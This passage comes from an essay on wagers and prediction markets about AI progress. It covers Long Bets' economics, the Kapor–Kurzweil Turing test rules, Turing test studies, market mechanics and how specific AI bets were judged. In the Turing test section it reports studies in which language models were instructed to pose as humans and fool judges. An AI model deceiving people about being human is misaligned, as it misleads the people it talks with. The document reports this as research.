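If both bettors are alive and agree on who won, that settles the bet. Otherwise, the Foundation decides. The loser can't refuse to pay, because the money has already left his account, but both sides depend on the Foundation. It cannot legally guarantee that the winnings will reach the chosen charity, though sending them elsewhere would damage its reputation.

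Long Bets requires equal stakes. It argues that odds-making is for gamblers and that a simple win or loss forces people to write clear terms. But this rule excludes many good bets. Ann and Ben, for example, would have to change their claim until one of them thought it more likely than not, perhaps by moving the deadline back. The growth bet, made at 4:1, would have needed a much lower growth threshold.

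### How confident a bettor has to be

In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (jefftk, 2019), the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked when a bet on Long Bets would bring more money to a bettor's charity than an immediate donation. He compared the bet with a donor-advised fund, an account that invests a donor's money until the donor picks a charity. He assumed that investments grow by 7% a year before inflation.

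Let G be the value of $1 after that growth. If each side stakes S, the winner's charity gets S(1 + G), while the same stake in a donor-advised fund becomes SG. The bet is better if the bettor's probability of winning is above

G / (1 + G)

In ten years $1 grows to $1.97, so a $1,000 stake would bring the winner's charity $2,967, compared with $1,967 from the donor-advised fund. To match the fund on average, the bettor needs to be 66% sure of winning. The longer the bet runs, the more confident he has to be, because the Foundation's half of the growth gets larger while the amount he can win from his opponent stays the same.

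Kaufman left out the $50 fee. Including it reduces the pot by $50 and raises the required probability to

2SG / ((2S − 50)(1 + G))

The table shows how many years a bet can run before it becomes worse than the donor-advised fund.

| Confidence of winning | Without the fee | $1,000 stakes, with the fee | $200 stakes, with the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 years | 5 years | less than the 2-year minimum |
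| 75% | 16 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 32 years | 29 years | 19 years |
| 99% | 68 years | 49 years | 28 years |

The figures in the first column match Kaufman's except for the last, which he gives as 75 years. With minimum stakes, a bet longer than 29 years is worse for the charity even if the bettor is certain to win. Lower returns would reduce the charity's loss from long bets. At 5% a year, if there were no fee, someone who is 75% confident could bet for up to about 22 years before the charity was worse off. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, gwern considered even a 3% return optimistic, because the Foundation takes half of it.

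The comparison treats a donation to the opponent's charity as worthless. Under Kaufman's assumptions, a bettor then needs to be 86% confident of winning for a 27-year bet to be worthwhile. If he thinks the other charity does half as much good as his own, and his opponent would not otherwise have donated, he needs to be only 72% confident.

In *Long Term Bets* (jefftk, 2019), Kaufman estimated that the Foundation's share of a 30-year bet amounted to a 41% fee, assuming 6% growth before inflation. He usually agrees to bets by email, and sometimes both sides put the money in an investment account. For people who want more security without the fee, he suggested that a trusted friend could invest both stakes and send everything to the winner's charity, and he offered to do this himself. This would avoid the 41% fee, but the friend would have to stay alive, solvent and interested for 30 years.

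A programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software agreed in the discussion of *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that the calculation was correct, but said that nobody uses the site to maximize donations. He gave the example of Warren Buffett, whose million-dollar bet against hedge funds was a tiny part of his wealth and a very public way to make a point. This is a fair defence for famous bettors, but an unknown bettor gets less attention for the same fee.

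Few AI researchers have bet for the attention either. *Betting on Bets*, by Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, describes three years of asking them for scientific bets in a magazine column. Almost nobody offered one, although everyone approved of the idea.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

The site's first bet is on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kapor bet that none will. If he wins, the $20,000 pot goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group; otherwise it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. At 7% growth, the winner's charity would receive about $72,000 after 27 years and the Long Now Foundation about $52,000. Kapor was willing to raise his stake, according to Kelly.

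*Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) includes both bettors' reasons. Kapor argued that people learn mostly through their bodies and feelings, and that most of this knowledge is never written down. A computer that learned from books would lack it, and a smart judge could expose the gap. Kurzweil expected scientists to copy the brain's methods with the help of tiny scanners in its blood vessels. He thought the resulting machine would then learn by reading, and that no simpler trick could pass a well-designed test.

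The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* require a much longer test than most researchers run. A committee of three chooses the judges and works out the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they nominate, fill two of the seats and choose the third member together. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with the computer and with each of three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews per trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

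- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a perfect imitation could fail. Suppose the judges can only guess, so each ranks the candidates at random and marks the lowest as the machine. The computer then meets both conditions in 36 of 64 cases, or 56%. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass. With three trials, the perfect imitation has a 92% chance of passing at least one, 59% of passing at least two and 18% of passing all three. The committee will have to choose between these standards, and Kurzweil and Kapor will want different ones.

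Kurzweil can also try more than once. Any committee member can call an early session by raising the money for it, although the Foundation need not run more than two before the final one in 2029. If two passes out of three were enough, a perfect imitation would have a 93% chance of succeeding in at least one of three sessions.

### Have language models already passed?

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time. They chose GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot.

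The 73% is less impressive than it looks. Judges who could not tell a person from a machine would choose the machine half the time, so if they preferred GPT-4.5 to real people, they were probably looking for the wrong signs. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never do better than 50%, and that the recent results come from a very simple version of the test, which people are bad at.

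Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, came closer to the conditions of the bet. They tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish, expecting it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the person, 16 mistook the machine for the person and three were undecided.

There were so few judges that their true accuracy could be anywhere from below 50% to about 64%. They typically asked about five questions, and had to answer another participant's questions in the same game. The model also had instructions to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one clue.

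The judges' methods matter more for the bet. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took slang as a sign of a person and the model used it freely. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings or tested for known weaknesses of language models. Kapor's nominee on the committee can push for judges who know this. But bodily experience, Kapor's preferred test, made no difference in the 14 exchanges where judges relied on it. Segersven had found the opposite in an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear.

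These results can't settle the bet, because only a session under its own rules counts. The same was true in 2014, when the organizers of a chatbot competition announced that a program had passed the test for the first time and Kurzweil received many messages about the bet. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that people still disagree about whether language models have passed.

Some traders on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, think Kurzweil may lose on a technicality. One argued that no company would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. Studies by Jones and Bergen and by Segersven and Henttonen are evidence against this, because written instructions were enough to make ordinary commercial models pose as people. It would be harder for a computer to hide superhuman knowledge and speed from a suspicious expert for two hours. If it failed for that reason,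 Kapor would win even though the computer had shown more than human ability.

In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. A month later, the page for Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed a related market at 52%. Metaculus's median date for a similar "long, informed, adversarial" test was May 2029, which also suggests a chance not far above one half. The 85% therefore looks high for a test this demanding, unless the forecasters expected a lenient committee or rapid progress in the remaining four years.

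### What an exchange offers

On an exchange, bettors do not need to find each other. One trader buys Yes for 20 cents and another buys No for 80 cents, at odds of 4:1. The exchange holds the dollar and pays it to whoever is right. Traders can leave early by selling to somebody else. But the exchange writes the terms, so traders who want a different test have to look for another contract.

Kalshi and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, have both listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI. An announcement is easy to verify, but OpenAI's managers decide whether and when to make it, and they may have commercial or legal reasons to announce AGI early, late or never. The price therefore reflects traders' expectations about both the technology and the managers' decision.

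Two Manifold markets show how much the wording matters. *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which a system exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test", and it refers to the Kapor–Kurzweil rules as one proposed standard. In December 2025, its expected year was 2032. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* depends on the Foundation's test, and a clarification reads: "No other Turing Test will play a role in deciding who wins this bet."

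If a system were capable of passing in 2028 but nobody tested it under the bet's rules, *AGI When?* could resolve to 2028 and Kurzweil could still lose the bet.

Kapor might also concede without a test. Kurzweil would then win the bet, but no computer would have passed the test that Barnett's question is about. The market on Kurzweil's victory would be hard to settle too, because its title is about who wins the bet, while its clarification relies on a test result. A Manifold trader predicted that hell would "break loose on prediction markets" if Kapor conceded. Private bettors whose contract refers to another bet can avoid this problem by agreeing in advance what happens if someone concedes that bet.

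### What it costs to lock up the money

Traders pay in full at the start, so the price of a long contract reflects interest as well as belief. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a certain $1 in five years is worth

$1 / 1.04⁵ = $0.82

Nobody who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would pay more than 82 cents for a Yes contract that pays $1 in five years, even if the event were certain. Because the prices of Yes and No add up to $1, No can stay at 18 cents although it is worthless. Anyone who read that price as a forecast would conclude that the event had an 18% chance of not happening.

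The cost also prevents trades between people who disagree. Ann, who thinks the probability is 30%, would pay at most 25 cents for Yes on a five-year contract. Ben, who thinks it is 10%, would pay at most 74 cents for No. Together they offer less than $1, so no price would get both to hold the contract to the end. At 4% a year, two traders' estimates have to differ by at least 22 percentage points for a five-year contract and 32 points for a seven-year one.

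Interest on open positions partly compensates traders for tying up their money. Kalshi began paying it in 2024, and Polymarket has paid a similar reward on some long contracts. If a trader earns 3% on the price she paid and could have earned 4% elsewhere, a contract certain to pay $1 in five years is worth about 95 cents to her. If she could have earned 7% in shares, the same contract is worth about 71 cents without interest and still only 84 cents with 4% interest. The exchange may also cut the rate before the contract ends.

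A loan against the position can help too, but only if the interest rate is low. Suppose a trader pays 90 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in five years. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, she gives up 19 cents of interest to gain 10. If the exchange lends her back 72 cents without interest, she has only 18 cents tied up and gives up less than 4. If it charges 4%, she is no better off than without the loan. Real-money lenders also risk the contract becoming worthless before she repays. Manifold has at times made interest-free loans to its traders, which it can afford because it creates the currency.

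Locked-up money probably explains little of the gap between Metaculus and Manifold on the Kurzweil bet. A trader who thought the probability was 85% would stop buying at 52 cents only if she could earn about 13% a year elsewhere. That is possible with play money, since some traders earn much more on short markets, but differences in wording are at least as likely to explain the gap. Locking up money also matters less when traders expect news soon. Someone who expects the price to rise from 50 to 70 cents within six months can plan to sell then instead of waiting until 2029.

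### Inside knowledge and changing law

Few people know when an AI company will release its next model or how well it performs, and some of them can trade. Someone who knows a model will come out on Friday can buy Yes at 30 cents and more than triple her money within days. OpenAI fired an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information on prediction markets.

Trades on inside information make the price more accurate, but they take money from people who bet without it. The risk is greatest in contracts on release dates, test scores and company announcements, and smaller in a contract on what AI can do in 2035, because employees of AI companies don't know that either. In a private bet, each person knows who the other is and can ask where they work. On an exchange, a bettor usually can't tell whether the person betting on No is a sceptic or has already seen next month's announcement.

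Long contracts also carry legal risk. Event contracts trade legally on exchanges registered with the CFTC, but whether states can apply their own gambling laws to them is still disputed. An exchange might lose the right to offer a 2030 contract in a trader's state before the contract settles. Before buying, the trader should check whether the exchange would then refund the purchase price, settle at the last market price or let her hold the contract to the end.

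### Why no exchange can pay out on extinction

An exchange could list a contract on human extinction, but only people who bet No could collect. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50% would still value a Yes contract at nothing if she had to hold it to the end, because she would not be alive to collect. She might buy it to sell later at a higher price, but then she is betting that other people will become more alarmed.

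A prepaid bet works only because the optimist trusts the pessimist to repay him. An exchange holds enough money to cover every payout, so the pessimist would have to deposit the repayment in advance, which has the same drawback for him as full escrow.

Neither an exchange nor Long Bets could pay out on human extinction, because no traders or charities would be left to receive the money. Contracts on a smaller disaster, such as an AI accident that kills a million people, could pay the survivors. But if the DEATH BETS Act became law, registered exchanges could not list contracts on death.

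## Judging the result and closing the bet

An exchange announces the result of a contract and pays the winner, but private bettors have to do both themselves. The simplest way is for the loser to concede. In Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, a fellow blogger wonders why Caplan has not contacted him about their 2011 bet on US education statistics. Caplan had forgotten the end date and thought the bet had another year to run, but the blogger checked and announced that he had lost.

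That worked because an official table held the answer. When no official figure measures what the bettors care about, somebody has to use judgment. An outsider has less reason to be biased than a bettor, but also less reason to answer an email twenty years later. A panel, like the committee for the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, dilutes the effect of one bad judge but takes more work to assemble. AI bettors have tried several arrangements:

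| Bet | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Karnofsky, world output by the end of 2044 | Caplan | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett, exam grades by January 2029 | Caplan, with an appeal to Tabarrok | Open |
| Barnett and Besiroglu against two readers, AI milestones by 2026 and 2030 | Nobody named | Barnett and Besiroglu conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander and a reader, image generation by June 2025 | gwern, if the two disagreed | Alexander won |
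| Christiano and Yudkowsky, a mathematics medal by 2025 | The bettors | Yudkowsky won |
| Marcus and Brundage, ten tasks by the end of 2027 | A panel | Open |

### Caplan as judge of his own bet

Karnofsky let his opponent, Caplan, judge their bet. Karnofsky wins, $5,000 against $1,000, if Caplan finds it "plausible" that world output reached four times its 2024 level, or fell to half of it, in any year up to the end of 2044. Quadrupling in 20 years requires average growth of 7.2% a year. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history.

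Under the bet's terms, output counts "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky's example is a world in which AI systems make huge quantities of goods for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking people. Statisticians might leave those goods out because the AI systems belonged to no country. Caplan has promised to try to count them. No official series could do this, so the bet needs a judge. The judge would have to value things nobody buys or sells, and the terms give no method for doing so.

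If Caplan wrongly ruled for himself, he would end up $6,000 better off. But the word "plausible" in the terms favors Karnofsky. If the best estimate of output is 3.7 times the 2024 level, with a reasonable range from 3.3 to 4.1, Karnofsky should win because the range includes 4, even though output probably did not quadruple. One reader joked about the bet ending at 3.99 times. Under this wording, Caplan would almost certainly have to pay in that case if he judged honestly.

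A small bias in Caplan's judging would matter little to Karnofsky. At 5:1, Karnofsky breaks even if the chance of an extreme outcome is 16.7%. If he expected Caplan to recognize only nine out of ten genuine wins, that chance would have to be 18.5%. An honest mistake is the bigger worry. Caplan expects AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, and someone with that view may judge the economy ordinary even when some of the figures are very strange.

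Karnofsky cannot appeal a ruling. Caplan named three backup adjudicators, Alex Tabarrok, Maxwell Tabarrok and Zixuan Ma, in that order, but they serve only if one of the bettors dies or becomes incapacitated. Letting Karnofsky appeal a disputed ruling to Alex Tabarrok would have taken almost no extra effort.

The terms also cancel the payment if either bettor dies or becomes incapacitated before the result, although a backup adjudicator still names the winner. This is fair for ordinary deaths, because it reduces both sides' expected profits in the same proportion. But Karnofsky is partly betting on a catastrophe. If a catastrophe halved world output by killing a third of all people, and the two men's chances of survival were independent, both would survive in only 44% of cases. In the other 56%, Karnofsky would have been right, but nobody would owe anything. Terms that passed the stakes to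 heirs, like those of Caplan and Yudkowsky's 2017 bet, would have avoided this.

One clause worth copying gives the loser three months after the result becomes unambiguous to pay and to concede in public, so that other people find out how the bet ended.

### How Caplan graded an AI against his own interest

Caplan's exam bet with Barnett is the best evidence of how he judges. After ChatGPT earned a D on his labor economics midterm, Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, bet $500 at even odds against AI getting an A on at least five of his six most recent midterms. The test is due by 30 January 2029. Barnett chooses the AI, which takes each exam once. Caplan must grade it on the same scale as his students, so he can't raise the standard without lowering their grades too. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace a flawed or unfairly graded exam with an older one.

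Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms do not explicitly require Caplan to return it on top of any winnings, though the bet makes little sense otherwise. If death or incapacity prevents either man from complying, Caplan's heirs keep the money, so Barnett could lose his stake even if he was about to win.

OpenAI released GPT-4 within three months. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, where 60 earned an A. He had expected a C that year. He almost deducted two more points from one answer for an omission, then realized that the question had not asked for the missing material. He first suspected that the model had been trained on his blog post, but in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* it scored 74 on a different exam, where 50 earned an A. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett imitated Caplan's "nitpicky" grading on the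 first exam and also gave it an A.

Caplan graded fairly but did not concede. He still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and noted that inflation was reducing the value of what he might have to pay. His estimate was reasonable at the time. An AI with a 90% chance of an A on each exam would get at least five As out of six 89% of the time if its results were independent, leaving Caplan an 11% chance of winning. Whether he has since conceded is unconfirmed.

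Caplan's record makes him a sensible judge for a bet the size of Karnofsky's. However, valuing an economy run by AI systems is much harder than grading a midterm, and he will have no class of students to help him keep his grading consistent.

### The seven milestones of 2022

In April 2022, a post on LessWrong estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and called for leaders to raise the alarm. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered by offering to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven milestones would occur. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, they wanted the other side to risk $3 to win $1.

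| Milestone | Evidence required | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | A public document with a score for each subject | Guessing earns 25%, so 80% is not high competence |
| A single training run that uses over 10³⁰ calculations or $1 billion of computing, self-driving excluded | An estimate at the lowest of three cloud companies' prices | The existing trend would reach it easily |
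| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | A public document | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS programming problems, with one answer each | A public document | Incorrect programs can pass its tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students | Christiano's criteria for his bet with Yudkowsky | Christiano may have exaggerated the difficulty |
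| A robot that does the dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | A video or report showing an error rate below 1% | Still a sound prediction |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Error rates from Tesla | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

Two readers took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the 2026 deadline, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the 2030 one. The offer did not explain how to accept it. A third reader replied that he was willing to take the bet and thought he had one, but Barnett had confirmed stakes only with the other two.

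Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance of at least two milestones by 2030 to break even. One critic therefore objected that people could accept the LessWrong post's 30% estimate and still turn down the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should consider them far more likely than 30%. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

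### Conceding before losing

A few months later, Google's Minerva model scored over 50% on MATH, where the previous best was 6.9%. Barnett, who had relied on other people's descriptions of the test, then downloaded the problems and saw that some were simple enough for ordinary mathematical software. He lowered his chance of winning to 50% for the 2026 bet and 25% for the 2030 bet, exactly his break-even probabilities. By November 2022, he expected to lose.

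GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with an average of 86.4% on MMLU, and readers began to claim victory. But the terms required more than 80% on each of 57 subjects, and a model with that average could still have scored lower on a few. Another reader pointed to a British plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer. Barnett answered that the $1 billion had to be the cost of one training run, not the cost of the machine. He had the better reading of both conditions, but he did not look forward to years of people declaring victory early, so he conceded on 16 March. Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid.

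When Barnett conceded, he said he did not think he had lost yet. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he said he could still win if, for example, people stopped publishing results on the benchmarks. He thought a win would probably come from a technicality and would not be very interesting. By September 2024, traders on Manifold gave the two men a 9% chance of winning the 2026 version and a 1.9% chance of winning the 2030 version.

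The bettors who conceded early were generous. If they still had a 10% chance of winning $1,500 from Helm-Burger, their expected loss from waiting was $300 in 2030, or about $215 in March 2023 at a 5% annual discount rate. They paid $500 instead. One winner accepted the money but wanted to be able to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

Barnett conceded a bet that he could have defended on its wording, but he kept much of the opinion that had led him to make it. One reader argued that he should now accept the original warning and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed because he saw a huge gap between passing tests and transforming the world. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically changes human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047.

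### Three years of arguing about five pictures

Alexander made the opposite mistake and claimed victory too soon. In June 2022, he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to put the right details on the right objects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they agreed to give the best available model five prompts on 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. One prompt was for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Alexander would win if three of the five prompts each produced at least one image that was "correct in every particular".

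Scott Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022), using pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers protested, so the head of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his staff grade the pictures. They accepted only one scene, a man looking at a cat in a top hat. They objected that the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and that the red basketball was closer to orange. Alexander agreed to wait before claiming the win.

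In January 2024, the same company gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. This surprised forecasters, who had put the chance of a pass at 90% in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). Later that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave a newer Google model four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. He tried to get a ruling from the head of Surge AI but couldn't reach him.

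On 1 June 2025, ChatGPT's 4o model got all five scenes right on the first try. The official judge, gwern, had to allow for a yellow tint to call the ball red, but agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander now thinks the graders were right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

### A gold medal and two deadlines

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the Olympiad would be able to win gold in one of the years from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. They used credibility as the stake and measured it in bits:

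If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight in the first case, and Christiano 1.1 times as much in the second. A reader thought this was far too strong for a question neither man had studied for long, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably change their minds less. Such a stake carries no risk of default, but other people can choose not to apply it.

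The two men had taken their question from the IMO Grand Challenge, which required the AI to be open source. Yudkowsky noticed this and said his 16% was for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he said he would have put 10% on a version that allowed attempts until the end of the year. He wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed a win on such an attempt, they "just weren't predicting the same event".

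In judging an attempt, he would follow the Grand Challenge by allowing the AI four and a half hours for each day's problems and giving no partial credit. A company could not try a hundred systems and report the best one. But he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

In July 2025, before both deadlines, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that its AI had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. About 8% of contestants receive gold, according to Luong and Lockhart's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the organizers certified Google's result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model without entering the contest. A commenter later reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

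Christiano had been more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problem, normally the sixth, giving it only a 4% chance. Neither company's system solved it. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that we can learn little about progress from the medals, because the other five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Yudkowsky won their bet, but the result is weaker evidence for his view of AI than it first appears.

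People who bet real money on the same medal may have been unpleasantly surprised by the terms. The contract *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* would pay if any AI won gold by the end of the year, but it relied on two outside challenges to confirm the result. Trades listed on its page priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, probably because neither challenge had recognized a winner.

The bettor in *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* saw a similar danger. He and Michael Vassar used conditions like those of a Metaculus question, but agreed that a closed-source AI would count. They chose Zvi to judge the result only if they disagreed. Whether Vassar has paid is unconfirmed.

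### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus will donate $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Otherwise, Brundage will donate $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, mastering the basics of a new video game and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Three are much harder: producing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar and discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement. AI can miss only two tasks for Brundage to win, so it has to manage at least one of these three. A reader thought these three went well beyond AGI and told Marcus he had probably got a good deal. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary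 Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance, but that forecast is nearly two years old.

A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide the bet, with broad discretion and months to do it if necessary. The judges have to consider what AI could do at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried. This protects Brundage if no company builds an AI that can write novels, but the panel may have to predict the result of an experiment nobody has run. Marcus and Brundage did not name the panel's members when they announced the bet.

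They have already amended two tasks. Biographies and obituaries must now match those in the New York Times in length and quality. After Daniel Litt raised concerns about the mathematics task, they limited it to 20 papers, all of which the AI must translate into a form that a computer can check. The new wording also limits how much extra reading a paper may require, but the number is still undecided and appears as "N [TBA]".

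Both men have promised to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so the result only changes which charities receive the money. This gives them less reason to dispute a close decision. Marcus has another bet, with Nathan Young, on robotaxis from Waymo and Tesla. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet Gary Marcus vs Nathan Young* (2025) stops accepting forecasts on 31 December 2026.

### Clauses that would have prevented the disputes

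- Early claims of victory: either side may claim at any time, but only the named judge can accept the claim, and a side whose claim fails must wait a year before making another. Alexander and Barnett's critics would have had less to argue about.
- A missing judge: name one person and two replacements who have already agreed to serve, and let them settle disputes as well as step in after a death. Helm-Burger asked for an arbiter, but the published terms never named one.
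- A judge with an interest in the result: choose someone who gains nothing from either answer. If bettors disagreed about the dishwashing robot, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to ask the first author of the paper or video about it, who would naturally like to say yes.
- Evidence that only one company can supply: let either side pay for a test, and accept any company's product. The self-driving milestone depended on figures from Tesla, and an equally good car from Waymo would not have counted.
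- Borrowed rules: copy them into the terms and delete the ones that don't matter, as Vassar and his opponent did with the open-source requirement.
- Conflicting statements: agree on one final text that replaces everything the parties said earlier. Christiano and Yudkowsky would then have had a single deadline.
- Vague exceptions: test each one on a recent event before agreeing to it. A reader wanted the 2030 bet cancelled if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down, but then couldn't decide whether OpenAI's months of testing before it released GPT-4 would count.
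- Early concessions: make them final, specify whether one partner can concede for the other, and reduce the payment to reflect the time left. At 5% a year, $500 due in January 2030 would have been about $359 when Barnett conceded.
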